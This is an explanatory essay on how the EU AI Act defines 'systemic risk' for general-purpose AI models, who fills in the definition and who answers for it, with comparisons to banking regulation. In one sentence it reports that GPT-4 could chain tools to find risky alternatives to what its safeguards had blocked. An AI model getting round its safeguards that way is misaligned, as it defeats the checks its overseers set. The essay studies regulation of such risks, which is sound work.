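# Who defines "systemic risk" in EU AI law, and who answers for the definition

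## The EU rules for general-purpose AI and what accountability means

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021 as a law about AI *systems*, tools that do a particular job, and sorted them by how dangerous the job was. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) were still working on the text. They added a chapter on general-purpose AI *models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products.

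The heaviest duties in that chapter fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. The Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence, Article 3(65). The European Commission has paraphrased it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. No company could run a safety programme on that sentence alone, because it leaves open which harms count, how large they must be and how a provider should look for them. Most of the work of settling those questions happens outside the Act, and there is disagreement about who should do it and to whom they should answer.

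### Systemic-risk models and high-risk systems

The Act also has a "high-risk" category, which is easily confused with systemic risk. An AI system is high-risk because of its product or field of use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Systemic risk depends instead on a model's "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A simple statistical tool that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk without posing systemic risk, while a frontier language model can carry systemic risk before any employer uses it. If a recruitment firm builds its ranking tool on that language model, the firm has the high-risk duties and the model's developer has the systemic-risk ones.

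National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, but the Commission alone oversees general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The AI Office is not a separate agency, and the Act's definitions treat any reference to it as a reference to the Commission, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

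The systemic-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2025. In July 2026, Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Classification as a systemic-risk model brings four duties, on top of those that every general-purpose provider has. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which reproduces the legal text, the provider must:

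- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
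- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

Nearly all of these duties depend on a term whose meaning someone else has to settle. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, point out that the phrase the Act uses elsewhere, "generally acknowledged state of the art", is the lowest standard in an established hierarchy, below "state of science and technology" and "state of the science". Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged", and it is unclear whether that sets a higher standard. The Act defines "serious incident" (a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and so on), but the legislators wrote the definition for malfunctioning AI *systems*. A model provider has to work out how it applies to a model built into thousands of other companies' products. The scope of the second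 duty depends on the meaning of "systemic risk".

### How the words get their content

A series of instruments fills in the definition. The further an instrument is from the Act, the less binding it is and the less elected politicians are involved in it.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (the AI Act) | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Yes, directly and across the EU |
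| Delegated act | The Commission; Parliament or Council can object | Yes |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No, though they announce how it will read the law |
| Code of practice | For general-purpose AI, independent experts, with the AI Office as facilitator | No; a provider that stays out must show other adequate means |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | No, but following it can create a presumption of conformity |
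| Risk document | The provider itself | It is not law, but the provider must be able to defend it to the AI Office |

A delegated act may change only "non-essential" parts of a law, but the Commission can use one to change the computing threshold at which the AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

The European Commission's guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission, but they can still settle who falls under the AI Act. The Act describes a general-purpose model in words such as "significant generality" and gives no numerical threshold. Under the guidelines, a model counts if it can generate language and its developer trained it with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, a measure of computing effort). The Commission also reads "placing on the market" to include some models that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential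 to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. The Court of Justice could reject either reading, but a company planning a training run will probably follow the guidelines rather than wait for a ruling.

The code of practice matters most for systemic risk, because the Act leaves part of the definition to it. *Article 56* lists "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level" among the subjects a code should cover. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw up the code; civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The resulting 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter names the risks that signatories must always examine.

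Until July 2026, the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes. The EU then removed that power. Legislators reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Member states can still give an opinion on the code through the AI Board, of which the Commission takes "utmost account", but they no longer vote on whether to approve it. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can still impose common rules by implementing act.

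"Limited legal effect" is legally accurate but rather understates the Code's effect in practice. A provider outside the Code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, and under Article 101 the Commission must take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. Micklitz and Sartor, who wrote before the Code existed, went further and saw no incentive at all to adopt codes of practice, a view that now looks mistaken.

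Harmonised standards work differently. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a specification with which compliance is "not compulsory". The European Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Experts draft the text, and only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to adopt it. If the Commission finds that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard has the presumption of conformity, which the Commission explains means that public authorities must prove non-compliance.

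A harmonised standard has no special legal status unless it is cited in the Official Journal. Commentators often leave out this publication step, but Smith stresses it in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, noting that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for AI. The European Commission has asked the two bodies to cover ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, and says the current work concerns high-risk AI systems. None of this work defines systemic risk. Article 55 allows for a harmonised standard on the systemic-risk duties, and until one is published, providers can rely on the Code to show that they comply.

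The chain ends with the provider's own document. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to writing a framework that includes its criteria for judging a systemic risk acceptable. Micklitz and Sartor describe the Act as "privatising law-making and law enforcement" within a broad public frame. That seems right for standards and company frameworks, but it fits delegated acts and guidelines badly because the Commission writes those itself. The concern there is more that an executive fills in the details of its own mandate.

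### Two meanings of "normative"

A passage in a standard is "normative" if a user must follow it to claim conformity, and it usually contains the verb "shall". The rest, such as background, examples and advice, is "informative". A standard can also refer normatively to a second standard, which, as Smith explains, then becomes part of what the user has to meet. The drafters of prEN 18286, the draft European standard on quality management for AI, avoided such references and put their comparisons with other standards into informative annexes so that companies could choose their own technical route.

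In ethics and law, by contrast, a "normative" statement is about what ought to be the case, and facts alone cannot settle it.

A rule about "acceptable risk" can be normative in both the standards writer's sense and the philosopher's. Article 9 of the Act allows a high-risk system on the market only if the risk that remains after all safeguards "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgement or what level of risk is acceptable. A standard could fill the gap with a clause like this invented one: "The provider shall treat a residual risk of serious injury as acceptable if it is below one in a million uses." The word "shall" makes the clause normative in the standards writer's sense. The clause is also normative in the philosopher's sense, because tests can estimate how often injuries happen but cannot show that one in a million is tolerable and one in a hundred thousand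 is not. Counting injuries while ignoring, say, an applicant whom the system wrongly turns down for a loan is also a judgement about whose losses matter.

The clause "Every test report shall carry a version number" is normative only in the sense that it is binding. An informative annex with examples of harm is not binding, but it is full of value judgements, and a busy compliance team may well check only the harms it lists.

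The accountability problem starts with clauses that are both technical specifications and policy choices. A committee made up largely of engineers and company staff can debate the one-in-a-million figure as a drafting and measurement issue. Once the Commission cites the standard, the figure acquires legal effect, and an authority that thinks it too lax must argue against a presumption that companies following the standard comply with the law. The question of how far citation makes such a privately written text part of EU law has reached the Court of Justice.

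The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, which the Commission then decides. But the test is whether the standard satisfies the legal requirement, and where that requirement is only the word "acceptable", a reviewer has little to measure the figure against. Systemic-risk models have no harmonised standard yet, so the company decides what is acceptable in its own framework, without even a standards committee.

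### Actor, forum and consequences

"Accountability" is a loose word. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that it had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a way to establish whether EU bodies were accountable at all before asking whether they were accountable enough. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is a term of praise for organisations that behave well. The mechanism is the useful concept here because one can check whether it exists.

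The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, less certainly, an interest group. For Bovens, the consequences may be fines, a forced resignation, a veto or ruinous publicity. He also allows for a forum that cannot punish anyone itself, such as an ombudsman who exposes a failing and leaves it to parliament to apply pressure. But he requires that consequences be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

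Bovens's test excludes much of what institutions call accountability. Publishing a document is transparency, which gives a forum something to work with but doesn't require anyone to ask questions about it. Consultation also falls short, because it comes before the decision and gives those who commented no power to make the decision-maker justify the result. Bovens criticised the Commission for documents on European governance that tended to blur accountability with stakeholder involvement. By his test, inviting hundreds of organisations to comment on a draft code may make the code better and more legitimate without making its drafters accountable.

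This definition of accountability helps separate two relationships that discussions of the AI Act tend to confuse. The first concerns the developers who create the risk. The provider is the actor, and the AI Office is the forum. Article 55 and the Code determine what the provider must explain, and the Commission can impose fines. Micklitz and Sartor mean this relationship when they link compliance to accountability. They borrow this sense of the word from EU data protection law, where an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

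The second relationship concerns those who define the risk, who are hard to identify. Legislators wrote a one-sentence definition, Commission officials wrote guidelines, outside experts drafted the Code with comments from companies and campaigners, and each provider writes a framework. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which conduct emerges from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He says a forum can respond by holding to account the organisation as a whole, the person at its head, any of its members, or each official for his or her own part. All four approaches are meant for large public organisations, but the people who define "systemic risk" do not belong to a single organisation. The Commission answers to Parliament and the courts for its own acts, but it is much harder to name a body that could require the Code's drafters to justify the risks they left out.

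The gap matters because providers can be fully accountable for following the rules while nobody is accountable for how the rules define systemic risk. Suppose a model contributes to a widespread harm that the Code does not list and that the provider, in good faith, did not identify. The provider may be able to show the AI Office that it tested for everything on the list and met its own criteria, but the people harmed would want to question the list itself. Parliament and Council can amend the Act, as they did in July 2026, so they have the power to change the definition for the future, but nobody has to explain the old one first.

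The Commission is both a forum and an actor. It facilitated the drafting of the Code, assesses whether the Code is adequate, and decides whether a provider has complied. It is the forum when a company defends its testing before the AI Office, but one of the actors when someone asks why the Code covers these risks and not others.

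## How the AI Act defines systemic risk

### A late addition

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category of systemic risk. It required little of companies that supplied pre-trained models, beyond cooperating with the firms that turned those models into high-risk systems. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble written just after the final political deal, describes how the Council's drafts then changed as different member states chaired it. The Slovenian presidency excluded general-purpose AI, and the French presidency then gave it its own title in the Act. The position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, covered general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, so a developer could have escaped the rules by banning such uses in its terms of service.

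Parliament moved more slowly, which gave it time to react. Its position of June 2023 covered every developer of a "foundation model", roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. Each developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to democracy, the rule of law, the environment, health, safety and fundamental rights. The negotiators who reached the deal of 8 December 2023 instead chose two tiers, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavy ones for the most capable. They used "systemic risk" to distinguish the upper tier. The definition does not name the environment, democracy or the rule of law, though "society as a whole" could include them.

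*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes the choice of the term "systemic risk" to time pressure, the loud public argument that year about existential risk from AI, and the example of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's platform law, which already used the term. The last two influences don't fit together very well. People who worry about existential risk focus on what the best models can do, while the DSA's approach is based on how many people a service reaches. The final definition mentions both "capabilities" and "reach", and many of its problems come from combining them.

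### The sentence and its parts

Article 3(65), as the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives it, packs four conditions into one sentence:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced such models.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
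- That impact must come either from "their reach" (presumably the models' reach) or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. So the Act treats risk as a matter of degree, but Article 3(65) gives no figure for how probable, severe or "significant" a systemic risk has to be.

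The wording of the third condition changed after the December 2023 deal. The provisional text required a significant impact "due to its reach, and with actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The final law uses "or due to" instead of "and with", so a risk that once needed both wide reach and harm to one of the listed interests now needs only one of them. For example, an outage of a model that thousands of businesses depend on would cost them a great deal of money without endangering anyone's health or rights, and it could meet the third condition through reach alone. It may not meet the first condition, however, because any widely used software can fail.

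The examples are in a recital, a part of the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret the law but cannot create duties of its own. *Recital 110*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website of the Act's text, contains two lists. The first, which is expressly open-ended, covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and to public or economic security, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The second gathers risks that "international approaches have so far identified", so some of the content came from outside the EU. It includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

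The legislators list discrimination and falsehood, along with weapons, as examples of systemic risk. Whether the first two fit the definition that the recital is meant to explain depends mostly on the meaning of "specific to".

### Three readings of "specific to"

If a new model sometimes gives useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, and the same company's model from two years earlier gave some too, it is not obvious whether that risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three ways to read the phrase. It could mean a category of risk that only the most advanced models pose. It could also mean a level of risk significantly higher in the most advanced models, even if the category is old. The third reading is any risk arising from capabilities the most advanced models have, including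 ones they share with weaker models, such as writing text.

| Risk | New category of risk | Markedly higher level of risk | Any capability they possess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Out, since older models pose the risk too | In, if newer models help attackers significantly more | In |
| Large-scale discrimination | Out | Arguable | In |
| False output ("hallucination") | Out | Probably out | In |

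Under the first reading, almost no risks would count as systemic. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* applies it to GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 listed bias, disinformation, weapons, cybersecurity, privacy and half a dozen other risks, most of which researchers had already found in smaller predecessors. The new risk came from the model's interaction with other systems, because it could chain tools together to find risky alternatives to what its safeguards had blocked. A definition that covered little beyond this risk would contradict nearly every example in Recital 110.

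The second reading is harder to apply because it requires a comparison. For biological weapons, the comparison is at least easy to state. Developers call the extra help that a model gives an attacker "uplift", and the risk counts if the newest models provide significantly more of it.

The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which training on feedback reduced some explicit biases in larger models, and other research in which implicit bias grew with size in the Llama and GPT families. They argue that large-scale discrimination still counts as a systemic risk because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. A provider's lawyer could answer that Article 3(65) concerns a model's capabilities, whereas popularity is a fact about the market. Recital 110 supports the academics, since it states that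 systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach", but a judge could decide either way.

False output is hard to classify as a systemic risk because newer models tend to make fewer errors. One test that Hacker and colleagues cite put the hallucination rate at 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the direction of change matters more than the figures. Judged by error rates alone, the risk shrinks as models advance, so it falls outside the definition. It might still qualify if a better model's errors are more convincing, an argument that Hacker and colleagues reasonably call "a narrow road". Suppose, with invented figures, that one false answer in ten misled the older model's users and one in five misled the newer model's users. The share of all answers that misled someone would then rise from 4% (40% × 0.1) to 5.8% (29% × 0.2), an increase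 of almost half, even though the error rate had fallen by more than a quarter. The classification therefore depends heavily on whether one measures errors or people misled, and the provider will normally be the first to choose.

If false output falls outside the definition of systemic risk, other parts of the Act cover little of it. The risk management duty in Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, and most chatbots are not high-risk.

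Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition than the second reading allows, but they conclude that the second reading prevails in law. In its support, they cite Article 3(2), which makes risk a matter of degree, and Recital 110, which describes systemic risk as something that increases. Against the third reading, they point out that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and to the computing power used in training. Those criteria would be a strange way to identify models that can write text, since nearly all models can. They add that the Code of Practice describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, and that the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific or unique to the most advanced models.

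The argument from the Act itself is good. The Code and the guidelines are weaker support than they seem, because both came after the Act and neither binds the Court of Justice. They are evidence of how the Commission and the Code's drafters interpret the law. That may be enough for a company deciding what to test next month, but it lets the people who apply the definition also provide the evidence for what it means. A court that started from Recital 110 could accept the second reading and still apply it broadly enough that "false, or discriminatory content" might qualify.

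Hacker and colleagues point out that the second reading also excludes from systemic risk any risk that is roughly the same in new and old models, even if it is high in both.

### What counts as an impact on the Union market

The market condition is surprising in a definition that also mentions public health and fundamental rights, but it probably comes from the Act's legal basis. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament and Council harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The AI Act rests on that article, as does much EU safety legislation.

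On a narrow reading, "significant impact on the Union market" means an economic effect. A biological attack would easily qualify. Discrimination can also qualify, though indirectly. Hacker and colleagues note that biased hiring tools keep workers out of jobs that suit them and that biased credit scoring cuts off access to capital, both of which distort markets in ways that economists can measure. Falsehoods that ruin a private person's reputation or degrade an election debate are harder to express as a market effect, and the narrow reading would exclude some of them.

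Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading. On this reading, the Union market is a legal construction that includes fundamental rights, so a serious effect on those rights is itself a market effect. The wording gives this some support, since it allows the market impact to arise "due to" negative effects on rights. Article 1 also gives some support, because it lists the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's aims. Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording is not conclusive, because it still seems to require a market impact in addition to the harm to rights.

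Hacker and colleagues' best argument is that the DSA also rests on Article 114 TFEU, yet its systemic-risk rules contain no market condition. Article 114 may therefore explain why the AI Act's drafters included the condition, but it did not force them to. Hacker and colleagues want guidelines or a new recital to confirm the broad reading for now, and they want the legislators to delete the condition later.

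It is unclear how many risks the condition would exclude in practice, since almost any harm on a large enough scale costs money. But it could still skew how providers describe risks. A provider that has to show a market impact will describe discrimination in terms of unfilled vacancies and lost loans, even though the main objection to discrimination is that it treats some people as worth less than others.

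### The moving target

Article 3(64) measures capabilities against "the most advanced" models, which change every few months. A hospital group and two hundred software firms might build their products on a model that leads the field when it is released. Eighteen months later, five models are better, but the old one still has the same weaknesses and the same users. Because it no longer matches the most advanced models, on a strict reading its risks are no longer systemic. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that when progress stalls and a dozen leading models have similar capabilities, it becomes unclear which of them count as most advanced.

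There is a case for letting the list of systemic-risk models change over time. The Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose AI mention "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" as one reason it may. If every attacker already has a tool that finds a certain kind of software flaw, defenders have probably had time to use it too, and the next model with the same skill adds little danger. This reasoning suits risks that people can build defences against, but it applies much less to a biased model that screens job applicants, because applicants do not become better able to protect themselves over time.

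The fixed computing threshold in Article 51 slows the movement, because a model trained above it is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities however old it gets. The threshold does not determine which risks the provider must look for. On the second reading of "specific to", the baseline also moves, and Article 3(65) does not specify which model to compare with. If each generation of models is slightly more dangerous than the last, a provider that always compares its new model with the previous one may never find a significant increase, even though the total increase over five generations is large.

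### Separating the risk from the models that carry duties

Hacker and colleagues trace most of these problems to the Act's mistake of using the definition of systemic risk both to describe a kind of harm and to help identify the companies that must address it. They propose separating the two uses. Systemic risk would mean a serious individual and collective harm that can spread at scale, whatever model it comes from. Their criteria for recognising it are the scale of the damage, whether it harms a group or institution beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it can cascade in ways that are difficult to predict.

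A separate provision would then specify which models are subject to the duties in Article 55. It could select them by training compute, benchmark scores, release date or the size of the company. Such limits would spare small firms, give companies a clear rule and let the AI Office concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. Legislators could state these policy reasons openly, without implying that the models left out cannot cause systemic harm.

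The current text of the AI Act is unclear about whether high capabilities alone make a model a systemic-risk model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", yet the same sentence allows a model to qualify through its reach in the internal market instead. Article 51 covers a model that meets "any of the following conditions", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* page, and the first condition is that the model has high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues think this cannot be the whole test, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would then be classified as a systemic-risk model without posing a systemic risk. They therefore read the definition in Article 3(65) into Article 51 as an extra requirement. Their reading is sensible, but clearer drafting would have made it unnecessary.

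Separation would burden some companies, because a wider definition would give providers of systemic-risk models more to assess. A frontier developer would have to examine discrimination in its model even if the model was no worse than its predecessors, while smaller developers whose models aren't classed as systemic-risk would still have no such duty. Anyone who thinks frontier companies should focus their limited testing on the few most catastrophic risks has a reason to keep the definition narrow, and better drafting can't resolve that disagreement about priorities.

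Legislators left the definition of systemic risk unchanged when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, which reproduces the amendments, shows new wording for "safety component" and two added definitions of company sizes, but no changes to Article 3(64) or 3(65). In the recitals, the European Union explains that the old definition of "safety component" lacked "the necessary clarity", but legislators apparently did not see the same problem with the definition of systemic risk.

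The same amendments dealt with "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. These tools do not need a frontier model, and Hacker and colleagues use the harm they cause as an example of systemic risk from ordinary models. The European Union describes the tools as enabling "abuse at scale" and bans AI systems that are designed to make such images, or that foreseeably make them without adequate safeguards. So lawmakers can address a widespread harm from less advanced models, but they did it by adding a specific prohibition and left the general concept of systemic risk unchanged.

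### How long a wider list becomes

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of where the list of systemic risks would end if the definition dropped its link to the most advanced models. The researchers searched three academic databases for work on systemic, societal, catastrophic and similar risks from AI, and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and the final review included 86 documents.

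The team used these to derive 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk.

Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition, but in practice they use it to mean "large-scale societal risks". The condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities does not visibly affect which risks they select. Their list therefore reflects academics' worries fairly well but is a poor guide to what Article 3(65) covers. "Governance", for example, is the risk that AI proves too complex and fast-moving for anyone to regulate well. "Harms to non-humans" includes the possibility of AI that can suffer. The 50 sources of risk include advertising-driven business models, races between developers and winner-take-all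 markets, none of which an engineer could find by testing a model.

A regulator could not simply copy the list into a rule. The team acknowledges that the categories come from a rapid first reading and that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and it takes no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. The categories also overlap, since large-scale discrimination is also a violation of fundamental rights.

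Systemic risks in this literature rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, as climate change does. Article 55 of the AI Act places the duty to assess them on individual providers. A company can test whether its model helps someone build a weapon, but it can do little to test whether ten companies' models are together eroding public trust. A definition based on model capabilities will favour the risks that a single developer can measure, whether or not anyone intended that.

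### Is the vagueness a fault?

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns uncertainty about general-purpose AI into a legal category and so makes it a permanent part of the law. In his account, legislators could not say what the dangers were, so they wrote "systemic risk" and left others to work out what it covers. He calls the definition recursive because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that exceed the present level. (The text has "match or exceed", so the leading model always qualifies, but the definition is still circular.) He also objects that the Act measures each new model against older ones, so neither companies nor the public can tell in advance what the law is trying to prevent.

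Carey's larger worry is that the decision about what counts as systemic risk passes to a drafting process with about a thousand participants and, in daily practice, to the developers, who have most of the expertise. He expects them to favour risks that they can quantify and model. Risks to fundamental rights, which are much harder to quantify, would then get less priority. He still wants general-purpose AI to be regulated, and he accepts that very detailed rules have the opposite fault of being unable to adapt.

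There is a good case for leaving the definition open. Carey retells the story of EU rules on fishing nets, which set a mesh size that let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching the large fish was wise, since the remaining stock was less likely to breed large fish. Carey uses the story to show how law depends on unsettled science, but it also illustrates the danger of fixing a precise rule too early. A closed list of AI risks written in 2021 would have missed most of what worried the negotiators two years later.

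Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that AI research is changing too quickly for stable legal categories, so lawmakers should treat their categories as provisional and have multidisciplinary bodies revise them regularly. She finds the Act too rigid, arguing that it treats systemic risk as a technical property of models and neglects the institutions and settings in which harm occurs.

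One critic finds the concept too loose and the other finds it too fixed, and both have a point, because they are looking at different parts of the definition. The link to the most advanced models is fixed, and only an amendment to the Act can remove it. Almost everything else is open, including which harms matter and how much harm is too much. Judging by the three readings, the Act may have fixed the wrong part, since the link to the most advanced models is the most likely to go out of date, while the open part contains the value choices that one would expect elected legislators to make.

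Openness is easier to defend if whoever revises the content does so publicly and gives reasons. Khutsishvili assumes that a body has this task, but the Act does not really provide one. The Commission's account of the Code is confusing on this point. The Commission says in its questions and answers that the Code should not define the Act's key concepts, but under Article 56 a code is expected to cover the type and nature of systemic risks.

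The same document's examples of systemic risk changed between versions. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) listed easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". The version that followed the third draft of the Code in 2025, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, keeps the first two examples and omits discrimination and disinformation. Both versions cite Recital 110, which had not changed. The Commission may have had a sensible reason, such as bringing its examples into line with the draft Code. But questions and answers are not law, so no one had to vote on the edit or explain it, and a reader who opens only the later version will not learn that the legislators named discrimination.

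## How banking law and platform law decide what is systemic

The AI Act's legislators took over the term "systemic risk", which EU law already used for banks and online platforms. Banking law defines the term and has a formula for identifying the banks that need extra safeguards, and central bankers and supervisors control most of the detail. Platform law lists harms without defining the term and requires each large platform to examine itself for them. The Commission checks the results afterwards.

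### The bank definition and the bank formula

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch the financial system as a whole, because other authorities mostly watched individual firms. Article 2(c) of its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in ..." that could seriously harm the real economy and the functioning of the internal market. Hacker and colleagues quote the original wording, but Parliament and Council changed it in 2019. Under the current text, harm to a single member state's economy can count. The definition also treats every type of financial firm, market and infrastructure as potentially important to the system "to some degree".

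"Serious" in the Regulation is no more precise than "significant" in the AI Act, but the Regulation does give a body, the ESRB, the job of working out what it means. The ESRB must identify and rank systemic risks, build a set of indicators with the EU's financial supervisors, and issue warnings and recommendations. Central bank governors hold most of the votes on its board, and the President of the European Central Bank chairs it. No board member may have a post in the financial industry or, since 2019, in a member state's central government.

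The ESRB cannot compel anyone to follow a recommendation, but the addressee, which might be a national supervisor or a member state, must tell Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done or justify doing nothing. The ESRB's chair must also answer questions before a parliamentary committee at least once a year. That meets most of Bovens's test for accountability, though Parliament has few sanctions against the chair, a central bank president, beyond bad publicity and a change in the law.

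The method for deciding which banks must hold more capital comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors. Its standards have no legal force until governments adopt them. The version now in force is *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2021). Technical amendments in *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023) take effect on 1 January 2027.

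The method measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and, by design, excludes how likely that failure is. A large, cautious bank can therefore score higher than a medium-sized, reckless one. The AI Act, by contrast, defines "risk" as a combination of probability and severity. Bank supervisors collect 13 indicators from a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. For each indicator, they divide the bank's figure by the sample total. They then average the indicators within each of five categories, with some unequal weights in the substitutability category, and take a simple average of the five results.

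Here is how that works for an invented bank:

| Category (20% each) | What the indicators measure | Bank's average share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2.0% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 1.5% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued | 1.0% |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume | 1.2% |
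| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets without a market price, securities held for trading or sale | 1.8% |

The five shares add up to 7.5%, so the average is 1.5%. The Basel Committee expresses scores in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so this bank scores 150. The cut-off on the Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page is 130. The bank therefore goes on the list, in the lowest of five buckets, and must hold extra core capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. In the top bucket the surcharge is 3.5%. The sample's total exposures at the end of 2024 were about €112 trillion, so a 2% share is roughly €2.2 trillion.

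Suppose the bank then sells most of its derivatives and its share of complexity falls to 0.7%. Its score drops to 128, and it leaves the list unless supervisors use their discretion to keep it there. The bank can calculate this in advance because the Committee publishes the sample totals and the thresholds. The score is relative, like the AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models, so it changes when other banks grow or shrink, but the Committee fixed the cut-off at the end of 2012.

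The arithmetic still involves plenty of judgement. No data can show that complexity matters exactly as much as size. If interconnectedness counted for 60% of the score and the other categories for 10% each, the invented bank (before selling anything) would score 125 and avoid designation. In 2013 the Committee found that the substitutability category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody, so it capped that category at 500 basis points. Its members evidently had a view of which banks mattered most and corrected the formula when its results didn't match. That seems a reasonable way to build an index, but it means the scores partly reflect what supervisors already believed.

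A bank's home and foreign supervisors may propose changes to its score only in exceptional cases. The home supervisor needs stronger justification to lower the bank's capital requirement than to raise it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. This should discourage supervisors from favouring their own countries' banks. The Committee then makes recommendations to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The Board and national authorities make the final decisions in consultation with the Committee.

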